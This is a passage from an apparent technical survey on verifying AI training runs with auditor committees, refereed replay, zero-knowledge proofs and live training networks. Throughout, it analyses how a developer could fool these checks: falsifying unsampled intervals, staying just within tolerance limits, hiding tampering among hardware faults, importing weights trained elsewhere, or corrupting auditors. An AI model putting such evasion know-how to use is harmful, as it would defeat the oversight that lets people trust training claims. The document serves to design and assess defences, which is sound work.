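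Results on computer code are closer to an auditor's work of checking a training run. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three or five solutions gave only about 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the solutions came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures were more strongly correlated on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted values. That is a bad sign for auditing, because a developer trying to hide something would presumably look for unusual cases that auditors' tools handle badly.

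*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with AI agents in place of students. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent. Many contained the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by several agents.

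Ron and colleagues see the experiment as strong evidence in favour of voting, because the average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three. But more than half of the single-program average comes from one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times. Voting almost completely removed that program's effect, since two better programs could always outvote it. Voting did little about the shared mistake, and the 95th percentile only fell from 429 failures for single programs to 419 for groups of three. A panel of auditors should likewise protect well against one incompetent member but poorly against an error that most members make.

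Newer models have replaced the ones in these studies, but there is little reason to expect the problem to go away by itself, because Kim and colleagues and Goel and colleagues both found that better models made more similar mistakes.

### Where the dependence comes from

The most serious cause of joint error is probably shared evidence. If the developer has falsified its logs convincingly, seven careful auditors who read them will reach the same wrong conclusion. Measurements such as electricity use help only if someone other than the developer supplies them.

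Shared tools have a similar effect. Seven auditors may run the same replay program, trust the same chip maker's signature, or use AI models with a common ancestor, perhaps without knowing that the models are related.

Many experts on large training runs have worked for the same few companies and bring the same habits of thought to an audit. An auditor who helped design a developer's logging system is likely to miss any weakness that the other designers missed. Choosing auditors from different places does not by itself solve this, as Knight and Leveson's results from two universities show.

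If all seven auditors hope for another contract from the developer, that hope can bias them in the same direction without any collusion. The threshold calculations would still treat their decisions as independent.

Governments can have the same effect by law. A government that wants a domestic company certified or a foreign one refused may be able to pressure every auditor in its territory at once.

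For this reason, f in the threshold formulas should count all the auditors that one cause could compromise, not just the organisations that someone suspects. If three of the seven are in one country, its government could block any certificate under a five-of-seven rule. If five rely on one manufacturer's signature, a single stolen key could be enough to obtain a certificate. In the 2022 theft from the Ronin network, which used a five-of-nine rule, one company held four of the nine keys. A scheme can guard against this by requiring approvals from different groups, for example at least one from each country, as well as a minimum total.

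It is very hard to prove by testing that auditors are independent. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* argues that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failures for software that must almost never fail. To be 95% confident that the seven auditors' joint failure rate is as low as 0.02%, an organiser would have to plant about 17,000 violations in test cases and see the panel wrongly certify none of them. Ruling out a rate of 5% would take only 59. Planted violations could therefore expose a large shared weakness with relatively few tests, but they could not establish the very low error rates calculated by assuming independence.

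## OVIG: a committee that repeats part of the training and votes

OVIG is a prototype in which several auditors replay the same parts of a training run and vote on the result. Su and colleagues designed it for organisations that want to adapt an open model to their own needs, which often pay another company to do the training. That company, the developer in OVIG, could save money by skipping some of the work, or it could plant hidden behaviour in the model. The auditors form a committee with an odd number of members, which certifies only that the developer ran the declared computation.

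### From the published task to the vote

The customer first publishes the whole task, including the starting model, the dataset, the training rule, the random seeds, the order of the data, the number of steps and the list of weights that the training may change. The customer records the task on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can secretly alter, using Merkle roots in place of the large files. The developer has nothing left to decide, so two honest developers would produce the same model apart from rounding differences.

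The developer then trains the model and saves a checkpoint every s steps. A run of a million steps with s = 2,000 has 500 intervals. When training ends, the developer commits to every checkpoint and to the finished model. Each checkpoint is both the end of one interval and the start of the next. The first checkpoint has to match the published starting model, and the last has to match the model the customer receives. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar single-auditor scheme without these links. It acknowledges that a developer could commit to segments of one run and hand over a model from another.

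A random number generated only after the commitment, such as the hash of a later block in the ledger, determines which intervals the committee will open. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an auditor should not reveal its choices during training, because once the developer has seen the last choice, it can fabricate the rest of the run without risk.

For each chosen interval, the developer gives every committee member the checkpoints at both ends, and each member replays the steps between them on its own hardware.

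Based on these comparisons, the developer's claim is certified only if a majority of the committee votes to accept it and every sampled interval passes. In a committee of five, two corrupt members therefore cannot certify a false claim or block a true one. A simple majority is enough because the developer commits to one public record. Every sampled interval must pass because an honest developer should have no falsified intervals.

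The committee can reach different verdicts depending on whether it counts members or counts votes on each interval. Suppose three of the five members each reject one interval, and each rejects a different one. If the committee counts members, a majority has rejected and the developer fails. If it counts votes on each interval, every interval has at least four approvals and the developer passes. A real falsification should look wrong to every honest member, so the choice would mainly affect honest developers with unlucky rounding. A joint certificate would still need to specify which count applies.

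### How much difference to allow

Members with different GPUs can get different results from the same training steps, so they need a limit on how much difference to accept. (The Verde system avoids this by making replay bitwise identical.) Each member calculates the gradient at its own endpoint and at the developer's endpoint, using the same batch of data, and compares the two gradients. Proof-of-learning compares weights instead, but two weight errors of equal size can have very different effects on what the model learns next, and gradients reflect those effects.

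The member sorts the differences by size and checks 23 points along the sorted list, from the 1st percentile to the maximum. An average might hide an error concentrated in a few weights, but the error should show up among the largest differences. The interval passes only if the differences are below the limit at all 23 points, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the gradients.

To set the limits, the customer or someone it appoints runs a short stretch of honest training before the developer starts, replays it on several kinds of GPU, and records the largest differences. These differences form the raw boundary, which Su and colleagues multiply by three for actual audits.

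Every member uses the same boundary, so it is a possible source of common-cause error. If the boundary is too loose, all five members will accept a falsified interval even if they replay it carefully. Su and colleagues assume that whoever calibrates the boundary is honest, and they let the committee check the calibration.

### What the tests found

Su and colleagues tested the boundary on four models: Qwen3-4B for text generation, BERT-large for text classification, ResNet-152 for image classification, and Stable Diffusion for image generation. They used ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. With the raw boundary, at most 0.433% of honest steps failed in any set-up.

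They then applied the tripled boundary to training that differed from the training used to calibrate it. Changing the auditor's GPU caused no false rejections. When the data changed, a boundary calibrated on mathematics problems rejected 11 of 1,000 honest intervals of training on general instructions.

These rates are for single intervals, and the rate for a whole audit is higher because every interval must pass. If 1.1% of honest intervals failed independently, an audit of 25 intervals would wrongly refuse an honest developer about 24% of the time. Adding committee members would probably not help much, since the mismatch comes from the boundary they share. Recalibrating for each dataset would be safer.

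Su and colleagues also tried five classes of attack. Four were shortcuts or changes to the declared procedure: leaving out part of a batch, reusing old gradients, calculating at lower precision than declared, and altering the input data. In the fifth, the attacker knew the boundary and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as possible without crossing that boundary. None of the attacks succeeded, whereas without a check the fifth changed 86% of the answers it targeted in the language model.

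In a separate test of the same kind of manipulation, the models' accuracy on ordinary benchmarks changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an evaluator who tested only the finished model would probably have missed the manipulation. However, all the detection results are for intervals that the committee opened, and in a real audit it opens only a few.

### What a sample can catch

Suppose a run has 100 intervals and the committee opens 10. The committee has a 10% chance of opening a falsified interval if the developer falsified one, and about a 90% chance of opening at least one if the developer falsified 20. Having five members replay the same 10 intervals makes the committee more likely to recognise a falsified interval among them, but does not raise the chance of opening one.

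The five members could instead each replay ten different intervals, covering 50 for the same amount of work. The check on each interval would then depend on one member's honesty, and a member who found a problem would lose a majority vote four to one.

*SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) avoids this problem. Each member picks its own random parts of the run to check. A member that finds a bad part tells the others, who replay it, and the developer fails if they agree. A corrupt member therefore cannot block a good run with a false accusation, and a bad part can be caught even if most members did not pick it.

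This table gives the chance of catching at least one falsified interval out of 100:

| Falsified intervals | All five members replay the same 10 | Each replays a different 10 | Each replays a different 10, but two members are corrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| 5 | 42% | 97% | 84% |
| 20 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Giving the members different intervals is better than giving all five the same ones, even with two corrupt members, as long as the developer cannot choose whom to corrupt after the draw. If the developer can see which member has the falsified interval, it needs to bribe only that member, whereas it would have to bribe three if all five had the same intervals.

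Nguyen and colleagues tested the sampling arithmetic on real training runs, though with models of at most 500,000 weights. They fabricated the last tenth of each run and had an auditor check 10 segments. In theory, at most 35% of these runs should pass, and between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of model. In the worst group, 22 of 45 runs passed. In 21 of those, the auditor had not drawn a fabricated segment. In the other, the auditor drew a segment in which 35 of the 50 steps were genuine, and it passed because the tolerance was loose. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an auditor would need to check 29 segments to catch such runs 95% of the time.

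Longer intervals reduce the amount of evidence the developer has to store. Su and colleagues estimated that for a million-step run, intervals of s = 2,000 steps cut storage 1,996-fold compared with saving a checkpoint at every step, from about 100 terabytes to 50 gigabytes. If five members each replay 5% of these intervals, the audit adds 14.3% to the total computation. It would add 25% if replaying a step took as much computation as training it, so a replayed step apparently takes less in their accounting.

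But long intervals make it easier to hide a short falsification. If a developer falsifies 20 consecutive steps and s = 1, it has falsified 20 intervals, and a 5% sample catches at least one of them 64% of the time. With s = 2,000, all 20 steps will usually fall in one interval, and the chance of catching them is 5%.

### Deposits

OVIG does not try to catch every cheat. Before training, the developer pays a deposit, which it loses if the committee rejects its work, and the aim is to make cheating unprofitable on average. Let p be the chance that the audit catches a cheat, r the chance that it wrongly refuses an honest developer, F the fee for the training, and L the deposit. Honesty pays better if

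(p − r) × (F + L) > cost saved by cheating + (1 − p) × V

Here V is anything else the developer would gain from an undetected cheat.

For the million-step example, Su and colleagues calculate a deposit of $2,436 if the committee samples 1% of the intervals, about $493 if it samples 5%, and $181 if it samples 15%. At 5%, the committee's work costs only $6.20. These sums are small because the job is cheap and the developer would be tempted to cheat mainly to save on computing.

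A frontier developer might gain much more from an undetected deviation, say $100 million. If p is 5% and r is 0.5%, the deposit would have to be about $2.1 billion. If p were 90%, about $11 million would be enough. For valuable cheats, raising the chance of detection is far more practical than raising the penalty. A deposit of any size might fail to deter a government with a military reason to deceive.

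### Auditors who approve without checking

OVIG pays committee members a fee that covers the cost of replaying, but its payment rules include no penalty for a member who skips the work. Su and colleagues assume both that participants maximise their income and that most committee members are honest. These assumptions are hard to reconcile, because a member who always votes to accept would earn the same fee and save the cost of the replay.

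Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, explain why this problem, known as the verifier's dilemma, is hard to solve. If the audit deters cheating, almost every run is honest. Auditors who care only about income then stop checking, because it costs money and rarely finds anything, and cheating becomes safe again. They prove that no payment rule can make it stable for everyone to be honest all the time if auditors can only report "pass" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking costs anything.

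Penalising auditors for approving bad runs reduces their incentive to skip checking but doesn't remove it. If a replay costs $100 and the penalty for approving a false claim is $10,000, checking is worthwhile only when more than 1% of claims are false. Rewards for catching cheats have the same weakness. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural-network computations, gives committee members a share of a guilty party's deposit, but that share is worth little when almost nobody is guilty. It could also tempt a committee to convict an honest party.

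### Planted flags and sealed votes

*Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the auditors something to find even when the developer is honest. The developer trains some stages of the run, a fifth of them in the experiments, with one of two alternative random seeds. These planted "flags" change the order of the data but are otherwise valid training. Real errors would be unsuitable because each stage starts from the previous stage's result, so an error would affect every later stage. The developer commits to a secret list of the flags before the audit.

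An auditor that replays a flagged stage with the normal seed gets a mismatch, so it tries one of the alternative seeds and reports which kind of flag it has found. It earns a reward for each flag it identifies correctly and loses twice that amount for each stage on which its report differs from the committee's verdict. An auditor that always reports "normal" without checking will be wrong about a fifth of the stages and lose money. Honest work is profitable when the reward for a flag is more than about six times the cost of replaying one stage.

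A lazy auditor could still copy a diligent one. To prevent this, each auditor first publishes only a hash of its findings. Once all the hashes are published, the auditors reveal their findings and the developer reveals its list of flags at the same time. *VeriLLM* (2025), which checks the answers of AI models, similarly requires each auditor to commit to its own computed result before learning which parts of it must be shown. In OVIG, the developer could withhold its second checkpoint until every committee member had committed to its own version.

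In the 2024 design, five auditors replay the same stages and at least three must agree. In tests on small image models, checking 50 of 1,000 stages took each auditor 6.1% of the training time.

The flags have a drawback when a developer really cheats. The developer has to claim that the falsified stage is one of the two kinds of flag. An honest auditor who finds that neither the normal seed nor one alternative matches will report the other kind without testing it. Each report is therefore a random choice between the two kinds, and a committee of five honest auditors catches the falsified stage only half the time. Another replay would show that the other kind does not match either, but the scheme gives an auditor who thinks cheating is rare no reason to run it.

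These auditors earn money by agreeing with each other. If four use the same faulty software and the fifth correctly reports a different result, the fifth pays the penalty. *It Takes Two* also bases payment on how an auditor's report compares with the others', and its guarantees assume that the others are honest. Such rules discourage laziness, but they could also discourage auditors from using different methods, the main protection against shared errors.

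### Collusion with the developer

Zhao and colleagues calculate that if one of the five auditors always supports the developer's false claim, the others must check 60% more stages to keep the same chance of catching it. With two such accomplices, they must check 300% more, and three accomplices can approve any claim. The scheme still rewards honest work if up to two auditors collude with each other.

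The other designs cover collusion in less detail or rely on how the committee is chosen. Su and colleagues exclude the case of a corrupt majority and leave the selection of members to existing methods. Nguyen and colleagues leave dishonest auditors to future work. *SEDULity* assigns participants to committees at random and requires a deposit for each identity they register, which makes it expensive for a developer to fill a committee with its own accounts.

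Random selection works best with a large pool of auditors. If only ten organisations in the world could check a frontier training run, a developer could build commercial ties with all of them before the draw.

### From fine-tuning to frontier models

An OVIG committee needs the dataset, the starting model and the checkpoints for every interval it opens, and the design keeps none of these private. That may be acceptable for a customer adapting a public model with ordinary data, but a frontier developer would have to give its training data and unreleased weights to five outside organisations.

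The tests were also small by current standards. Most of those on the language model trained only about 25 million of its 4 billion weights, and the cost estimates use a single consumer GPU. For a model trained on thousands of chips, each member of an OVIG committee might need a large cluster just to replay one interval. The method behind *Training Witnesses* has worked on complete training runs of models with up to 2 billion weights, some spread over several machines, and slowed training by at most 19%, but it relies on one trusted auditor.

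OVIG covers only deviations that visibly change the gradients. It does not cover attacks on the optimiser's stored state, the running averages that some training methods use to adjust each step. The fifth attack suggests that a developer can do little harm while staying within the boundary, although Su and colleagues tested only one such strategy. If the published dataset contains examples that teach the model harmful behaviour, every replay will match and the committee will correctly certify the run.

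## Verde and zero-knowledge proofs: certifying with one honest party or none

An OVIG committee needs an honest majority because its members settle disagreements by vote. If honest replays match exactly, someone can instead check who is right, so one honest party is enough. A cryptographic proof could in principle remove the need for any honest auditor, but nobody has yet produced one for a large training run.

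### Finding the first difference

In 2013, Canetti, Riva and Rothblum described refereed delegation, a method that lets a person with a weak computer settle a dispute between two people with powerful ones. If two parties run the same program from the same starting point and report different results, then at some step both began with the same numbers and ended with different ones. At least one of them got that step wrong. The referee finds the step by comparing hashes and recomputes only that step.

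Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) adapted the method to machine learning in *Verde*. Most of them work at Gensyn, a company building an AI computing network from machines whose owners do not have to trust each other. In Verde, a customer hires two or more companies to do the same training. For a joint certificate, the developer would do the training and the auditors would repeat it.

Suppose the run has 400 steps and the model has a single weight. The developer and one auditor each save a checkpoint every 20 steps and send the referee its hash. The hashes agree up to step 140 and differ at step 160. Both parties rerun steps 141 to 160, hashing the weight after every step. These hashes agree up to step 146 and differ at step 147.

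Both parties therefore had the same weight before step 147, say 3. The training example for that step has an input of 2 and a correct output of 4, and the learning rate is 0.1. Each party lists its operations:

| Operation in step 147 | Auditor | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the weight by the input | 6 | 6 |
| Subtract the correct output | 2 | 2 |
| Multiply by the input to get the gradient | 4 | 2 |
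| Subtract 0.1 × gradient from the weight | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The lists first differ at the gradient. The referee multiplies 2 by 2, gets 4, and rejects the developer's result. The developer calculated the last line correctly from a false gradient, which is why the referee has to look for the first difference. The developer cannot invent a new list of operations at this stage, because in Verde the hash of a checkpoint already covers the operations that led to it.

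Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing one operation in a real model, such as the multiplication of two large matrices, takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The referee can settle some disputes without recomputing the operation. If the developer used a different operation from the one it declared, the referee can see this from the description of the model. If the parties disagree about a weight they both took from an agreed checkpoint, only the honest one can produce a Merkle path for its version.

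In the example, each party repeats 20 steps and then one step again, or 5.25% of the run. With 20 checkpoints at every level, the repeated share stays below 6% however long the run is:

1/20 + 1/400 + 1/8,000 + … = 1/19 ≈ 5.3%

With 100 checkpoints per level, it is about 1%, but storage for a model with 8 billion weights grows from a few hundred gigabytes to a few terabytes.

### Why one honest party is enough

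Suppose six of seven auditors are corrupt and approve a false claim. Under a five-of-seven vote, the developer gets its certificate. If a referee settles disagreements instead, the honest seventh auditor reports a different result and wins the dispute, because anyone who disagrees with a correct computation must have made an error at the first step where the two differ. If there are more than two results, the referee can compare them two at a time.

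A corrupt auditor who objects to an honest run loses in the same way. Requiring all seven of seven auditors to agree makes it just as hard to get a false claim certified, but it lets any one auditor block a true certificate. A referee removes this tradeoff for claims that auditors can check by exact replay.

If every party is dishonest and they report different results, the referee rejects all but one and accepts the remaining wrong result. If they all report the same wrong result, there is no dispute and the developer gets its certificate. The developer therefore has to corrupt every auditor who repeats the work, whereas with a vote it would have to corrupt only enough auditors to reach the threshold.

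The method protects much less against honest mistakes. In the earlier example, a bug in shared software hid a violation from all seven auditors 5% of the time. A referee would not reduce that 5%, because the auditors would all agree. Arun and colleagues say that the parties must be unlikely to collude or to suffer related faults, for example by renting the same data centre. Verde also adds a shared dependency, because all the parties use the same arithmetic library to make their results match. It would be safer to publish exact rules for the arithmetic and have auditors write separate programs that follow them.

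The referee has to be honest too, but its task is so small that anyone allowed to see the disputed numbers can repeat it. Arun and colleagues suggest that a program on a blockchain could eventually serve as the referee, though Ethereum, the obvious candidate, has no built-in floating-point arithmetic.

### Getting identical results

Without exact reproducibility, an honest auditor could lose a dispute because of its hardware. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPU calculating 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001. NVIDIA's A100 returns the correct answer, 0.0020, but its L40S returns 0.

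Verde's library, RepOps, makes every chip add in the same order. Each entry in a matrix product is a long sum, and RepOps adds its terms one after another. A GPU can still calculate many entries at the same time, but some of the chip is left idle. In their introduction, Arun and colleagues put the extra time for large matrix products at under 30%, but their detailed tests show about 35% on one GPU and 60–70% on another. Training a Llama model with about a billion weights took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on the smaller T4. Since at least two parties must train the model, the total on A100s is about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run. The 2025 version also worked only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per party, while developers commonly train large models at lower precision on thousands of GPUs.

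Gensyn has since dealt with the single-GPU limit. It trained *OPEN-1B*, a model with 1.6 billion weights, on a cluster. Gensyn fixed the order in which examples enter the run and the order in which machines combine their gradients, so one ordinary GPU can replay any step. Since nobody can replay the whole run on one machine, many auditors each certify individual steps. Someone would have to assign the steps to make sure all of them are checked. If auditors chose at random, about 37% of the steps would go unchecked even with as many audits as steps.

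So far, Verde has been used commercially to judge the outputs of AI models. In August 2025 Gensyn introduced Judge, an evaluation system built on Verde, whose first uses included prediction games about AI reasoning. Binance's *Gensyn's Vision* lists auditable training among the products Gensyn planned to build from the third quarter of 2026. *OPEN-1B* appeared in September, but Gensyn was both the developer and the audit's designer.

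Srivastava and colleagues' rounding method offers the same one-honest-auditor guarantee. Rounding 64-bit results to 32 bits removes most small differences between GPUs, but it fails when two values lie on either side of a rounding boundary. When rounding to whole numbers, for example, 2.4999 on one GPU becomes 2 and 2.5001 on another becomes 3. The developer therefore records which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor copies that decision when its own result is also near the boundary.

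This made training take 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the developer and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor, which compares well with RepOps. But the rounding records for a model with 117 million weights took up about 18 megabytes per step, or 18 terabytes for a million steps. Auditors needed only about 20 of the roughly 90 million decisions recorded at each step. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a developer who knows the auditor's GPU could choose some rounding decisions to get a model it prefers. It could only choose among models trained on the declared data, so it could not freely insert a backdoor.

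Arun and colleagues object that rounding errors may not always stay within the extra digits. Badash and colleagues object to the overhead of both methods. Under their own method, the developer only has to report which type of GPU it used. They worked out how three generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and add, then simulated them on an ordinary processor. The simulation reproduced every matrix product they tested, up to 4,096 by 4,096 entries. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reports a similar result for running finished language models. These tests do not cover complete training runs, but such a simulator could suit a Verde referee, who needs to recompute only one operation.

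### Who could repeat a frontier run?

*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) cites estimates of $60 million to $120 million for training Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024. If seven auditors each repeated the run at around $100 million, the audit would cost far more than the original training. Few organisations besides rival AI companies, cloud providers and some governments have enough chips to repeat it. A full second run therefore seems realistic only when the stakes are exceptionally high or rival developers agree to audit each other.

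Checking a sample of the training and disputing only a mismatch is more practical. Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production* describes a version in which one company does all the training and commits to its checkpoints. An auditor then reruns one randomly chosen interval of the training, and a mismatch leads to the usual dispute.

Suppose a $100 million run has 2,000 segments, so replaying one costs about $50,000. Seven auditors who each replay 50 segments, with no overlap, spend $17.5 million in total. If the developer falsified 20 segments, the auditors have about a 98% chance of replaying at least one of them. With a referee, a single auditor who finds a mismatch can prove it and block the certificate instead of being outvoted.

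The same auditors would usually miss a single falsified segment. That segment could be enough to do harm because, as *OPEN-1B* points out, a few training examples can plant a backdoor. Gensyn relies on a large penalty to deter such cheating, but the penalty has the same weakness as OVIG's deposits.

Exact matching may also be too strict for very large runs, because chips occasionally miscalculate without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect about 100 to 1,000 such faults in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. If each fault fell in a different segment and changed the weights, auditors who replayed 350 of the 2,000 segments would find roughly 18 to 175 mismatches in an honest run. A workable rule would have to tolerate isolated faults, and a dishonest developer could try to hide its changes among them. The referee can at least identify the operation that went wrong, and a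 hidden batch of training examples should look very different from one wrong digit. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list the general problem of telling faults from tampering as unsolved.

### Proofs that need no second run

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data it used. Producing the proof takes the developer extra work, but anyone can check it in seconds. Auditors would not need to vote, because one person with a correct checking program could verify the proof alone.

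Such proofs rely on the fact that some calculations are much easier to check than to do. Suppose a developer multiplies matrix A, with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), by matrix B, with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). It claims that the product C has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). An auditor picks random numbers, say r = (1, 2), and checks whether

A × (B × r) = C × r

Both sides equal (63, 143). If the developer had changed the 50 to 51, the right-hand side would be (63, 145). For large matrices this check takes far less work than repeating the multiplication, and a few random choices will almost certainly expose a false product.

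The check needs exact arithmetic. GPUs round their results, and the two sides of the check round in different places, so even an honestly computed product can fail. Existing proof systems for AI therefore convert the model to whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, add that the proof has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total, with the system processing one layer at a time.

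In 2025 Arun and colleagues estimated that proving a computation takes at least 10,000 times as much computing as running it. Xia and colleagues report a factor of about 1,000 for fine-tuning models with 3 to 13 billion weights, where one step takes two to four minutes to prove. This kind of fine-tuning leaves most of the weights unchanged, so it is easier to prove than training from scratch. Even at a factor of 1,000, proving a 90-day run on the same chips would take nearly 250 years.

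*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo et al., 2026) avoids most of the computation by proving less. The developer commits to its finished weights, the auditor then chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them. For a model with 13 billion weights, the tested parts of the calculation took 131 seconds to prove. The proof contains no information about the training, so the computation it needs does not depend on the length of the training run, and it could only support a claim about a test score.

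### The 36-month blueprint

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a deployable proof of concept for frontier training is possible within about 36 months (by mid-2029), with an overhead of 2–10%. They expect special-purpose verification chips to take six to ten years.

In this design, the developer commits in advance to its training procedure, dataset and starting weights. During training, its GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer at every step. The auditor installs a device on the network cables between the machines and hashes the traffic. This is meant to stop the developer from inventing a consistent record of training that never happened.

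When training ends, the auditor signs the completed record and then reveals a secret number it committed to beforehand. This number determines which steps and values the developer must prove. The developer reruns those calculations and produces a proof that they match its record and the network traffic. The proof follows the GPU's rounding rules, so values don't have to be converted to whole numbers.

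Most of the saving comes from sampling. For each matrix product it examines, the auditor picks 4,605 entries, enough to catch a change to 1% of the product's entries almost every time. This takes roughly 100,000 times less work than proving every entry. Proving one complete step of Llama 3.1 405B would still take 1,024 GPUs about seven hours and cost $14,000. Proving every step of a 100,000-step run this way would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times as much as the training. The blueprint instead budgets about $326,000 for ten complete steps and some 10,600 smaller checks. Almost all of the 2–10% overhead comes from making the training repeatable and hashing it as it runs.

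Arun and colleagues' factor of 10,000 applies to proving an entire computation, whereas the blueprint's low overhead applies to spot checks. A proof makes each spot check reliable and keeps the data private, but does not make a rare falsification easier to find. If the auditor samples 1,000 of 100,000 steps, the chance of catching a single falsified step is about 1%.

The design still needs an honest auditor, because an auditor who tells the developer the secret number early lets the developer falsify everything outside the sample. Several auditors could reduce this risk by each committing to a number and adding the numbers at the end. The total would stay unpredictable as long as one of them kept its number secret until then, although a corrupt auditor could stall the process by refusing to reveal its own. The network device is harder to share, and all the auditors would need a way to confirm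 that nobody had tampered with it.

Thirteen research and engineering problems remain. The riskiest is proving the gradient calculation for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use, which nobody has done yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues set a first target of only a million weights, and say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the method. Developers also need faster repeatable software for attention, the part of a language model that relates words to each other, because the gradient calculation for attention currently runs 23–82% slower in repeatable mode. Another unsolved problem is how to match the traffic on the cables to the numbers in the training record.

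The measured part of the overhead comes from a model with 7 billion weights on eight GPUs. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use different parts of their network for different inputs. All three are increasingly important in frontier training. The 36-month estimate therefore looks optimistic for the training that developers most want to keep private and regulators most want to check.

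### What an exact match leaves open

A perfect replay or proof shows that the developer followed its declared procedure, but that procedure may still have been a bad one. Gensyn says Verde can confirm that the declared model and data produced an output, but not that the output is correct. The blueprint goes slightly further, since a developer could prove that a public filter flagged less than an agreed share of its data, though the value of that proof depends on how good the filter is.

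*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) extends the one-honest-party idea to judging which of two models is more accurate. Two parties with opposing interests report how each model performs. If they disagree, the referee checks one disputed answer against the truth, which is enough to identify the liar and choose a model nearly as good as the better one. This method might help auditors compare two models' test results if the test questions have correct answers, but it would not help them judge whether the testing was thorough enough.

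Neither method can rule out other training. The network device in the blueprint would reveal extra steps on the cluster it monitors. If the developer used twice as much data as it declared, seven random checks would detect this 99% of the time. But the developer could train on another cluster and could bring the results into the certified run. If it trained a model elsewhere and declared the finished weights as its starting point, every later step would replay correctly. If the declared starting weights are random, auditors can prevent this by regenerating them from a published seed. The blueprint does not yet include a complete check of where the starting weights came from.

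## Psyche and Bittensor: validators in live training networks

Most of the designs so far have run only in their inventors' own tests. Psyche and Bittensor are working networks in which many parties sign statements about a training run while it is in progress. Both train language models on computers that belong to different owners and communicate over the internet. The signatures determine whether training continues on Psyche and who gets paid on Bittensor, but they do not certify a developer's claim to outsiders.

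### Psyche's witnesses

Psyche comes from Nous Research, a company that develops open language models. Its *Democratizing AI* describes a program on the Solana blockchain, called the coordinator, that keeps the list of participating machines and moves the run from one phase to the next. The coordinator also supplies the random numbers that determine which data each machine trains on and which machines also act as witnesses, so witnesses are participants in the run rather than outside auditors.

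At each step, every machine trains on its share of the data and sends the others a compressed version of the change it would make to the model. The witnesses record which results they received and send these records to the coordinator. Training continues if a quorum of witnesses reports. Otherwise, some of the machines save a checkpoint and the run waits until enough machines are ready to resume. LambdaClass, which helps develop Psyche, describes the same rule in *Lambda's new strategic partnership with Nous Research*. Neither account gives the size of the quorum, so it is unclear from them how many witnesses must fail to report before a run stops.

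Each witness's record is a Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. When a result arrives, the witness runs it through several hash functions to get positions in the row, and sets the bits there to 1. Suppose result A sets positions 2 and 5, and result B sets positions 5 and 7. If result C corresponds to positions 2 and 7, the record will show C as received even if it never arrived. A result that was recorded will never show as missing. Nous Research accepts occasional false entries because the filter uses few resources, although a Merkle tree would give a definite answer.

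### Received, but perhaps not correct

Even a perfect record would only establish that a machine shared its result. Witnesses could not distinguish a machine that did the training from one that skipped it and sent plausible numbers. Nous Research wants other machines to repeat some of the work and compare results, but says a practical version of this check is "still an open problem".

Rounding is one obstacle. Another is that each machine sends only the largest parts of its update. Because the machines' copies of the model differ slightly, two honest machines with the same data might select different parts. If one sends positions 3, 8, 12 and 20 and the other sends 3, 8, 12 and 25, they share three of the five positions. Nous Research combines several measures of similarity because a cheat could match the positions but falsify their values. As with OVIG, the limits for these measures have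 to come from tests on honest machines. Nobody yet knows how far an attacker could steer the model while staying just within those limits.

A live network also has little time to check results. On Psyche, a result from step 10 goes to the witnesses during step 11 and enters the model in step 12. Another machine of the same speed would need about one step to repeat the work, so a thorough check would take all the available time. If a later check found a false result, the network would have to keep it or go back to an earlier checkpoint. Psyche saves a checkpoint at the end of each epoch, which lasts perhaps 500 steps.

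### A quorum at every step

A committee that certifies a finished run votes once, but Psyche needs a quorum at every step, so small failure rates accumulate over an epoch. In the earlier five-of-seven example, honest auditors wrongly refused a certificate about 0.4% of the time. If a live network lost its quorum that often, independently at each step, roughly 85% of its 500-step epochs would stop early.

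Frequent random draws also give corrupt machines many chances to control a quorum. Suppose a network has 24 machines, six of them corrupt, and at every step it draws five witnesses, four of which must sign. The corrupt machines fill at least four of the five places, enough to forge a quorum, in only 0.65% of draws, but there is a 96% chance that this happens at least once in 500 steps. In 37% of draws they fill at least two places, which lets them stop the run by refusing to sign. If all 24 machines acted as witnesses and 17 had to sign, the six could neither forge a quorum nor block one, but every step would need many more messages.

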